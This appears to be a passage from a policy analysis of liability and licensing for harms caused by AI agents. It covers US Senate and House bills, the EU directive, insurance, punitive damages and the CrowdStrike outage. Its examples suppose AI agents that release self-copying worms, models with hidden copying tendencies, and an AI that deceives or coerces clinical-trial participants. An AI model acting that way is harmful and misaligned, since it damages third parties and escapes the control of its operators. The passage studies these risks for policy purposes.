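Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend the federal hacking statute. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, their bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. After the breaches of 2026, the large developers would find it hard to deny that they had reason to know. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that a person intended the break-in, so the bill would close most of the gap that protects developers under the current statute.

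The bill sets a different standard for operators, but reports differ on what it is. In MeriTalk's account, an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. In 葉's account, the operator must know that the agent will cause such damage. The start-up knew it was running an agent but did not expect a worm, so it would be liable under MeriTalk's account but not under 葉's. The word "recklessly" is also awkward to apply to a program, because recklessness is a human state of mind.

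Murphy has said that the heads of large AI companies would have to develop their products responsibly or face prison. Unlike the threat of damages, this threat does not weaken when a company runs out of money or splits the damages with others. But the phrase "had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, and prison would be easier to justify if the final wording required proof that an executive ignored a known danger.

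At the September hearing, law professor Paul Ohm suggested letting victims of an agent's attack sue both its developers and its deployers under the hacking statute. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would also impose strict liability on both when an AI-related attack kills or seriously injures someone. Strict liability would not apply to a worm that only destroyed data.

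#### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley also sponsors an older bill with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, the *AI LEAD Act*, which treats AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings, and strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which makes it difficult for a developer to argue that a hidden copying routine was not part of its product.

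A victim would still have to prove a defect, which for a defective design normally means identifying a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. This is fairly easy when a saw lacks a safety guard, but much harder for a model whose own makers cannot fully explain its behaviour. The bill helps somewhat by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

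Deployers face the same liability as developers only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the claim against them if the developer is in the case, subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay any likely judgment. Anyone who uses a system for personal or commercial purposes counts as a deployer. The freelancer who ordered the worm would therefore be liable for intentional misuse, while a claim against the freelancer who made an innocent request would normally be dismissed.

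Holding deployers liable only if they modify a model or intentionally misuse it is sensible when the model misbehaves unprompted. But it may spare the wrong party when a start-up lets its agent publish without review, because granting careless permissions is neither modification nor intentional misuse. A victim could argue that the start-up is itself a developer because it designed and coded the agent it sells, and the definition of "developer" seems broad enough. If a court disagreed, the start-up would escape liability even though it could most easily have prevented the harm, and the victim would have to prove that the model was defective.

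If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place to the same extent. This gives a start-up a good reason to prefer a solvent developer that American courts can reach over a free model from an unknown one. Before offering their systems in the United States, foreign developers would also have to appoint a representative there to receive lawsuits, which would make some of them easier to sue.

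The rule for altered models is less clear. A developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. People remove safeguards from open-weight models so often that a court might decide the developer should have anticipated it. Developers of open-weight models would then get the least protection from the exception, even though they have the least control over their models after publication.

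The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under it. An indemnity from the start-up might still be valid, because it would change only how the two companies divide the damages, and the victim could still collect everything from the developer. Another weakness is that the bill lists individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, but not businesses, so a company whose machines caught the worm might have to persuade an attorney general to act for it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes similar rules on modification, misuse and contracts in a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn.

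#### The developer as a last resort

According to Weil, the Rhode Island and New York bills rest on the principle that somebody should be liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent about it, the developer is liable, however careful it was.

Holding developers liable only when no user or deployer was negligent comes closest to the cheapest-preventer test. The freelancer who ordered a worm would pay for the harm it did, the start-up would pay if it had set permissions carelessly, and the developer would pay if the cause lay in the model. Developers would also have a reason to help their customers keep good records, because evidence of a customer's negligence would free them from liability. Much would depend on who had the burden of proof. If victims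 had to show that no user or deployer was careless, they would often lose because logs were missing. If developers had to prove that somebody else was at fault, missing logs would count against the developers, who are best able to insist that logs are kept.

But as Weil describes the rule, the developer's liability depends on whether anyone else was at fault, regardless of whether that person can pay. A victim of the stranger with the altered model would have a claim against someone who can't be found, and the developer would owe nothing under this rule.

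Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act seems to place primary responsibility on the developer. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would have a simpler case, usually against a company with money. But if the developer pays for harm caused by the start-up's careless permissions, the start-up has less reason to fix them unless the developer can recover the cost or threaten to stop supplying it. Neither account explains how the draft treats deliberate misuse or altered models.

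#### The European directive

Only the European Union's rules are already law. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and does not require the victim to prove that the maker was careless. The start-up would count as the manufacturer of the agent it sells, and the developer as the maker of a component. If a defective model made the agent defective, a victim could claim the full amount from either company. The directive also bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe victims.

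Its rules of evidence may matter more than its rules on fault. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. Both rules raise f, the chance of winning, by making a defect easier to prove, which is where American victims are weakest.

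Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A developer whose model did something unprecedented would surely try this defence. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and someone who alters a model at home to commit a crime is not selling a product. The directive will therefore rarely help when someone has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

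The directive also compensates only natural persons. A family could claim for photographs that the worm destroyed on a home computer, but a shipping company could not claim for halted ships or lost business data. NotPetya did most of its damage to businesses. If an agent released a similar worm in Europe, the directive would leave most of the loss out of D, the damages the agent's makers would expect to pay. Corporate victims would have to rely on each country's ordinary liability law.

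## When the damage exceeds what anyone can pay

Even if every country held whoever released a worm liable for the full loss, victims could collect only what that person or firm had. The larger the loss, the more of it goes unpaid, and the less the threat of damages does to prevent it.

### Harm beyond the firm's assets

In the precaution formula, the damages D cannot exceed what a court could take from the firm, however large the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident stands to lose only $30,000, the same as if the accident could do only $30,000 of harm.

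Suppose the coding firm has $1 billion, and one of its agents might release a worm that does $10 billion of damage. A precaution would cut the annual chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That saves society 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million a year, but it saves the firm only 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $500,000. If the precaution costs $2 million, the firm would not buy it. If the worm could do $100 billion of damage, society would save $50 million a year and the firm would still save $500,000.

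These figures assume that a court always holds the firm liable, so better evidence or a stricter rule cannot improve them. Higher damages would not help either, because the firm already loses everything.

The limit also encourages firms to take on too much dangerous work. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of billions of dollars of harm, only because it can lose no more than that $100 million. Without the precaution, the coding firm's agents cost strangers an expected $10 million a year, but the firm counts only $1 million of that, so it will run them even if they earn just $3 million.

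The effect on care is weaker under negligence, where the coding firm expects to pay $1 million a year if it is careless and nothing if it is careful. That difference is still too small to justify a $2 million precaution, but it would justify an $800,000 one, which the firm would reject under strict liability. The firm would need assets of $2 billion under negligence, or $4 billion under strict liability, for the $2 million precaution to be worth buying. The earlier argument for strict liability is therefore weaker for the very largest accidents, at least with respect to care.

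A firm can also choose to have few assets. A developer could move its riskiest tests into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay anyway, but in the United States they are reluctant to.

### How much a worm could cost

The $10 billion in the example is about what NotPetya cost, and researchers have estimated higher losses from hypothetical attacks. In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that a worm that attacked common Windows services and destroyed data could do $50 billion or more of direct damage in the United States. In 2019, a project involving the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge modelled malicious software that spreads by email, locks files and reaches about 30 million devices within a day. The project estimated a worldwide loss of $85 billion to $193 billion, of which insurance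 would cover about a seventh at most.

These figures come from scenarios, and Weaver and Paxson called them approximations at best. Businesses depend more on computers now than they did in 2004, but many also keep better backups, so it is hard to say whether the estimates are too high or too low.

The freelancer's $20,000 would cover 0.00004% of a $50 billion loss, and a start-up's $5 million would cover 0.01%. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) adds that people who misuse AI on purpose are also often judgment-proof, because a court may be unable to reach the money of a terrorist group or a foreign government.

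A laboratory the size of OpenAI could probably pay for another NotPetya and perhaps for a $50 billion worm. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, more than any of these damage estimates. But most of that value is expected future profit, and a disaster would destroy some of it just when the victims needed it. A bankruptcy court could give victims shares in the reorganised company, though the shares might not be worth much by then. Weil and colleagues doubt that even rich developers can cover the worst cases alone, such as the failure of an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, where damages might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

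### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches its customers' computers for attacks. More than 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. This single release did billions of dollars of damage within hours, and everyone knew who had made it. No hacker or AI agent was involved, and the update could not copy itself.

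CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, although 97 per cent were working again by 24 July.

The usual estimate of the loss is $5.4 billion. Gizmodo notes that this covers only American companies in the Fortune 500, so the worldwide total must be higher. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and says its lost revenue and extra costs came to $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

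More than two years later, the victims have recovered very little through the courts. Airline passengers sued for negligence, but a federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). An appeal panel also ruled against them (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). In September 2026 a passenger asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). Shareholders also sued, claiming CrowdStrike had misled them about its testing. They lost in January 2026 and did not appeal.

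In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's own suit against CrowdStrike proceed on claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the ruling suggests that Delta's contract will cap any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyers have put that cap in the single-digit millions, at most 2 per cent of the airline's loss. The cybersecurity specialist Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that such terms can leave a customer with only "a nominal victory in court". The two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026.

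CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, puts its expenses from the outage, after insurance, at $60.1 million in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next. The total is about 3 per cent of the $5.4 billion. The company expects much of its future spending on the matter to go on legal and professional fees. Its insurers are covering its settlement offers to customers in full, and the offers were too small to affect its results.

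Investors punished the company far more than the courts did. The share price fell 32 per cent in 11 days, wiping out $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). That may well have frightened other software companies into testing their updates better. But the share price recovered, and in early 2026 CrowdStrike bought back stock at an average of about $366 a share, compared with about $343 just before the outage. CrowdStrike says it has kept most of its customers, though new sales take longer.

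CrowdStrike could have paid much more than it did, but contracts and an airline statute limited what it had to pay to a small fraction of the harm. A worm's victims would be in a somewhat better legal position because most of them would have no contract with the firm that released it, although the airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike either.

The victims' own insurers covered some of the loss. United Airlines says that all but one of the insurers on its cyber policy paid their share of its claim, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite, whose share was $5 million, argues that unnamed third parties had already compensated United in full, as Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports. Such insurance helps victims but gives software makers no reason to avoid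 faulty releases, unless the insurers go on to sue them.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A firm with $1 billion could buy insurance against a $10 billion accident, but it has little reason to. If the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, full coverage would cost at least $10 million a year, and nine tenths of that would cover losses the firm would never have to pay. Shavell shows that people with few assets may therefore be rational not to buy liability insurance. Many governments require it for drivers and for hauliers of hazardous waste, and a government could also require it for firms that run agents.

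The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can check that the coding firm has taken the precaution. If it can, it can cut the premium from $10 million to $5 million for a firm that has. The firm then saves $5 million by spending $2 million, which is what society would want. If the insurer cannot check, it charges the same premium either way, and the fully insured firm saves nothing by being careful. That is worse for safety than no insurance, since an uninsured firm would save $500,000 by being careful.

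Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches this conclusion with a formal model and a smaller example. A person with $100,000 who might do $1 million of harm gains $100 by cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover from an insurer who can observe care, the gain is $500. If the insurer can't observe care, the cover weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays for the accident and because the premium leaves the person with less to lose, for example $90,000 after paying $10,000 for a policy.

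Insurers could easily observe some precautions against runaway agents. They could check which agents hold passwords to a public registry, or require a live feed from the system that logs approvals. It would be much harder to tell whether the staff who click "approve" are paying attention, or whether a new model has a hidden tendency to copy its work to other machines. A questionnaire would not be enough. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could truthfully have answered that it monitored many of its runs, but it was not monitoring the one that went wrong.

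The alternative is to let only firms with a certain amount of money take part. A minimum asset rule works without anyone having to observe how careful firms are, and it doesn't weaken the incentive to take care for firms that meet it. But it shuts out poorer firms whose work is worth the risk. Shavell's earlier paper describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm, though the expected harm is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would willingly have paid the $100,000. So Shavell finds that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm. If the law let only firms with $10 billion run coding agents, only a few very large companies could do so.

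Neither rule does much about someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Weil and colleagues concede that it would be hard to make such people carry insurance.

### What insurers are willing to cover

The entire cyber insurance market may be too small for the largest risks. According to a Munich Re study that Weil and colleagues cite, the market was worth $14 billion worldwide in 2023 and would reach about $29 billion by 2027. A single $10 billion claim would seriously harm a market of that size.

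Insurers are good at covering car crashes because crashes mostly happen independently, so a company that insures a million drivers can predict its total claims fairly well. A computer worm, however, hits thousands of policyholders on the same day. AI agents could also cause many claims at once, because many start-ups build on the same few models and a fault in one model could cause accidents at every start-up that uses it.

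In November 2024, Weil and colleagues cited a law firm that had not yet seen AI exclusions in ordinary insurance policies. A year later, the *Financial Times* reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

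After the NotPetya worm, Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. By then Lloyd's had told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies.

A developer that can't get insurance because of these exclusions has its own money at stake, which may make it more careful than if it had a policy from an insurer who never checks on it. But victims have less to collect. Requiring insurance that nobody will sell amounts to a ban. Weil (2024) accepts that result in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposing that a developer may not deploy a system unless an insurer will cover it or investors will put up enough capital. This is reasonable if insurers refuse because the system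 is dangerous, but they may refuse only because they have no accident records to set a price from.

### Sharing the cost among firms

The American nuclear industry handles the same problem by pooling liability. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each large power plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors, including those that had nothing to do with the accident, have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further loss.

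Suppose ten AI firms with $1 billion each joined such a pool. It could pay the victims of a $10 billion worm in full. The firm that released the worm would still lose only its own $1 billion, so the $2 million precaution would still save it just $500,000. But the precaution would save the other nine members $4.5 million between them, so they would have good reason to require it for membership and to send inspectors. Nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants.

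AI developers would probably find this harder. They compete fiercely, and a rival's inspector would see methods they want to keep secret. Competition authorities might also object to a group of leading firms deciding who may run agents.

Weil opposes the cap on liability more than the pooling. Losses above the cap fall on the public, which is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This is convincing as an argument about incentives, but a firm that would go bankrupt paying $1 billion does not behave differently because its legal liability extends to $10 billion.

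### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Gabriel Weil's main proposal is to charge firms for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he calls some harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and accidents too expensive for any plausible insurance policy to cover, such as one that kills a million people. Courts can't collect damages for these harms afterward, but they could add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in a lawsuit over a smaller accident that might easily have become a catastrophe.

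Suppose running an agent carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 million. It also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lesser accident with a similar cause. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages for each lesser accident, the firm expects to pay 0.001 × $1 billion, also $1 million. A precaution that halves both chances then saves the firm $500,000 in expected punitive damages, the same as the expected catastrophic loss it prevents.

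In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

Weil acknowledges that American law is an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. Some states, including California and New York, forbid insurance against punitive damages, which complicates Weil's proposal to make developers buy insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's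 dangerous capabilities. State legislatures could change much of this, but not the constitutional limit. Weil still argued for the whole package in a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If it thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000, the award in the first example would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That is a fair answer to regulators who claim to avoid the problem, but it is less help to a firm that has to predict the jury's estimate in advance.

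A firm's assets also limit the punitive damages it can pay. A firm with $1 billion that owes $100 million in compensation cannot also pay $1 billion in punitive damages. If lesser accidents had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, each award would have to be $100 billion, which hardly any firm could pay. The method therefore works best when lesser accidents are fairly common and the firm is rich.

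### When the first accident is the disaster

If the first serious accident is irreversible, there is no earlier case in which a court could have awarded damages. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter enough when the worst threats do not produce near-misses first, and doubts that politically realistic policies would do much about such threats.

Deterring releases of self-propagating code may be less hopeless than this suggests, because many worms fail. They may contain mistakes or reach machines that are already patched. A court could treat an incident like Anthropic's on PyPI as a near-miss if the package had tried to copy itself. But a more capable agent would make fewer mistakes, so small accidents could become less likely and a worm that works the first time more likely. Punitive damages would then lose their effect as the danger grew.

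Firms might also avoid punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. The coding firm, for example, could find a way to stop only the small accidents that serve as warnings. Weil recognises this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would tie the size of the award to how closely the two risks are linked. A victim would receive a large sum only if the cheapest ways to prevent that kind of accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. Engineers would have to work out that link, and *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is largely an appeal for their help.

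Concealment may be a bigger problem in practice. Anthropic searched its old test runs for incidents and published what it found. If each incident could cost a firm $1 billion, its lawyers might advise it not to search. Higher damages would then lower q, the chance of liability.

Instead of relying on an earlier accident, a government could charge for the risk in advance, through an annual fee equal to the expected harm the firm couldn't pay for. For the coding firm, the fee would be 0.001 × $9 billion, or $9 million a year, falling to $4.5 million if the firm took the precaution. The precaution would then save the firm $4.5 million in fees and $500,000 in ordinary liability, a total of $5 million, which equals the gain to society. But the government would have to know the size of the risk and be able to see whether the firm had taken the precaution, in which case it could simply require the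 precaution.

### Prison for executives

People can be sent to prison regardless of how much money they have. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison might make people take enough care when the threat of losing their assets would not, though prison is expensive for society.

The threat of prison can lead an executive to approve a precaution that the threat of damages would not lead the firm to take. Suppose an executive would give up $20 million to avoid a likely sentence. If an accident were certain to lead to conviction, halving its risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would be worth only $10,000 to the executive. But the firm pays the $2 million for the precaution. If that spending cuts the executive's bonus by $5,000, the executive will approve it, even though the firm would gain only $500,000. Because the money is the firm's, the executive might also approve precautions that are not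 worth their cost.

If the chance of conviction is only 10 per cent, the precaution is worth $1,000 to the executive, who then prefers the bonus. The firm's assets don't limit the threat of prison, but that threat still depends on finding the culprit and proving guilt. Prison sentences also have an upper limit. A court can't make a life sentence a hundred times longer because the harm was $1 trillion instead of $10 billion.

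American food law shows how strong the threat of prison can be and where it weakens. The Peanut Corporation of America went bankrupt in 2009 after its products spread salmonella in an outbreak linked to nine deaths. Its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, had knowingly shipped contaminated food, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind another salmonella outbreak, each got three months. Prosecutors did not have to prove that they knew the eggs were contaminated, because food law can hold managers criminally responsible for violations they had the power to prevent.

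A similar rule for AI would reach executives who never wanted their agents to break into anything. Judges would probably keep the sentences short, as they did for the DeCosters, since long ones are hard to justify for people who did not know. A short sentence might still be enough if conviction were likely, given the evidence that certainty deters better than severity. The surest way to make conviction likely would be to punish executives for the missing safeguard even when no accident follows, and Gervais and Nay suggest endangerment offences that would do this. Suppose inspectors had a 1 in 10 chance each year of catching an executive who ran agents without the required approval step. A penalty that the executive would pay $100,000 to avoid would then deter as strongly as the $20 million sentence after an accident.

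## Licensing and other controls before a release

A law that punishes executives for a missing safeguard can be enforced before any accident, but a firm can still start work without the safeguard and hope that no inspector comes. Under licensing, the firm may not start until an authority gives permission, which the authority can refuse or later withdraw.

Controls before a release matter most for a firm that could not pay for the harm it might do, such as the coding firm with $1 billion whose agents might release a $10 billion worm. A $2 million precaution would save society $5 million a year but the firm only $500,000, so the firm would not take it. A licensing authority could make the precaution a condition of running the agents. If the agents earn the firm $3 million a year, it would rather spend $2 million than lose that income. This works even if no victim could find or sue the firm,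 and even if the firm could not pay $10 billion.

The authority could also refuse permission, and on these figures it should. Even with the precaution, the agents would cost society $7 million a year ($2 million for the precaution and $5 million in expected harm) but earn $3 million. The firm would still want to run them because it would expect to pay only $500,000 a year in damages.

### Choosing between regulation and liability

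In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares lawsuits with safety rules that an authority sets in advance. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer is likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

Firms usually know more than officials about their own work, which favours liability because it lets firms choose their own precautions. The start-up in the coding example knows which passwords its agents hold and how carefully its staff read requests. But it knows little about the hidden tendencies of a model it bought, and even the model's developer may not know much. An authority that received incident reports from every laboratory might notice a pattern that no single firm could see.

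The authority would still have a hard job, because it would have to work out how much care is reasonable, as a court does in a negligence case, but without an accident to learn from.

The next two considerations favour regulating self-propagating code. The damage can exceed the assets of almost any firm, and the victims may never trace the code to its source, or its author may live outside their courts' jurisdiction. However, an anonymous user who can avoid a lawsuit can usually avoid a licensing authority too.

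Liability costs less to administer than licensing, because courts act only after an accident, while a licensing authority has to review careful and careless firms alike. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of releasing a worm that does $1 billion of damage, and reviewing each firm costs $200,000 a year. If the reviews halve the risk, they prevent $500 million of expected harm for $200 million. If the initial chance is only 1 in 10,000, the same spending prevents $50 million. Licensing every program that fixes spreadsheets would therefore be a waste, but licensing agents that can publish code unattended might be worthwhile.

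Shavell concludes that societies should generally use both regulation and liability. Regulators can set a minimum standard, and liability gives firms a reason to do more when they know of a danger the regulators have missed. For the same reason, he would not let a firm escape liability merely because it had followed the rules.

### Six layers borrowed from transport

A licensing scheme must define what triggers it, what an applicant must show, who checks it, and what happens when the authority withdraws permission. Shruti Rajagopalan's paper, whose abstract appears on Marginal Revolution, bases a six-layer design on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers (firms that move goods or passengers by road). The layers are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. The transport rules show what each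 layer might require of the start-up.

Registration puts a named person or firm on an official list. The start-up would have to register itself rather than each agent, because its agents may last only minutes. American hauliers similarly register as businesses, not for each trip. The law would also have to define who must register. It could base this on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is fairly easy to check but is a poor guide to what a start-up lets the model do. For this danger, a better test might be whether a firm lets its agents publish code, or log in to other people's computers, without a human's approval. But a firm can grant that permission in an afternoon, so officials would find it harder to notice.

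An identifier lets people match what they see to an entry in a register. Aircraft carry a registration mark, and most registered drones in the United States must broadcast an identifying signal in flight. Proposed IDs for AI agents would serve the same purpose.

Verification means checking safety before the activity starts. An airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness, and the start-up might have to show that its agents cannot publish a package without approval. Governments often leave the inspection of ships to private classification societies, which the shipowners pay. These societies may have expertise that the government lacks, but an owner can look for a more lenient one.

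Financial responsibility means proof that the operator can pay for accidents, usually through insurance. The federal minimum for trucking companies that carry ordinary freight is $750,000, which would cover very little of the damage from a computer worm.

Lifecycle traceability requires records throughout a machine's use, like the maintenance history of an aircraft. The start-up would record which version of the model it ran, when the developer retrained it and who changed its permissions. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards" to report how agents behave in use.

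Finally, the authority can suspend the activity. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. About three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which took all the company's driverless cars off the state's roads without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. Suspending the start-up's licence would stop it from starting new agents, but would not stop a package that was already copying itself.

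Registration, identification, financial responsibility and traceability mainly help after an accident, because they make the responsible firm easier to find and more able to pay. They may also deter a firm that expects to face a lawsuit. Suspension can prevent a second release, but only verification can physically prevent the first, so a scheme aimed at irreversible releases depends heavily on how good its checks are.

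### Laws that require disclosure

None of the main laws on advanced models in California, New York or the European Union requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds a growing consensus on the milder requirement that developers write and publish safety frameworks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

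California nearly adopted a stricter rule. A state Assembly committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) says that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in a dangerous setting.

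Incident reports could help regulators learn about a danger before a disaster, but the state laws define incidents fairly narrowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, although they also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer. A firm that stopped a worm before it caused harm might not have to report it.

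The EU's AI Act gives officials more power, although developers can still release a model without getting approval first. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

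The American government relies mainly on voluntary measures. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

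Yet the same administration's Commerce Department has already used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The department had lifted the controls by early July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Export controls can stop a release quickly, but developers have little guidance on what they must prove to get permission.

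### Bills that would require permission

Several bills in Congress would go further, but none is law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty before a release | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Obtain approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Pass government tests and meet safety standards | Yes |
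| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, rewritten since | Publish a safety framework and undergo audits | Yes, in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee since July | Be able to shut the system down | Yes, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November | Submit to a review by the National Security Agency | Yes, until a deadline |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework and a report on the model | No |
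| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a framework | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, but no approval needed first |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model and that independent organisations would do the checking. They think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

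The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This combines a check in advance with a penalty afterwards, much as Shavell recommends. States could adopt stronger protections, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem, because most measures would start only after 18 months. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

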